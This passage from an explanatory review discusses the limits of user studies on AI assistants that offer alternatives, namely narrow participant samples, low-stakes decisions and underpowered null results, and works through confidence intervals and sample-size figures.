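The people in these studies are mostly young, educated or already used to AI. ChoiceMates recruited through a university's online community, and Xie and Qi recruited through university mailing lists and campus boards. No participant in either study was over 35. The DiscoverLLM trial's participants were older, with an average age of 42, but the trial accepted only people who used AI at work at least once a week. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half the participants used AI every day, and all had completed at least 200 earlier studies on the same recruitment website. Such people may read instructions and options more carefully than most.

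These studies leave out people who rarely use AI and almost everyone past retirement age. None looked separately at people who have trouble reading long text or who use a screen reader, for whom three descriptions may take far more than three times the effort of one. None compared beginners with experts in the same product either, although research on choice overload suggests that more options could affect the two groups differently.

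The decisions were also minor. People wrote short stories, browsed posts, planned a dinner or picked a fabric shaver. None of the seven studies covers medical treatment, pensions, legal disputes or job offers, where an assistant's alternatives could matter most and people may feel least able to judge them. The medical and insurance trials cover some of these decisions, but experts or a pricing program prepared the options.

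An agent that settles on one approach may write thousands of lines of code, or book a flight, before the user learns that there was an alternative, whereas someone who picks the wrong laptop from a list can usually change their mind before paying. Showing options could therefore be more useful with agents than in shopping, but the interruption may also be a bigger drawback. There are no human trials from which to estimate either effect.

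### When "no significant difference" means very little

Several of these studies report no significant difference, but that doesn't show that options do no harm or no good. Xie and Qi report that people did not feel less in control when the AI spoke first, and call this an important null result. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.14 when the AI spoke first and 4.89 when it didn't, but with 14 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 1.0. A study this small could easily miss a half-point loss in perceived control.

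People rated their decisions 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when they used ChoiceMates than when they used the web. That is a large difference, but with 12 people it was not statistically significant. The lack of significance doesn't show that the tool had no effect on decision quality.

Evidence of no effect requires precise estimates. The medical trials of decision aids described earlier were, taken together, precise enough to rule out a large average increase in felt regret. No experiment on alternatives from a language-model assistant comes close to that precision on regret, or on the quality of choices that depend on what the user wants. Kim and colleagues would have needed about 450 people in each arm to measure the difference between DiscoverLLM and the plain model to within 5 points either way.
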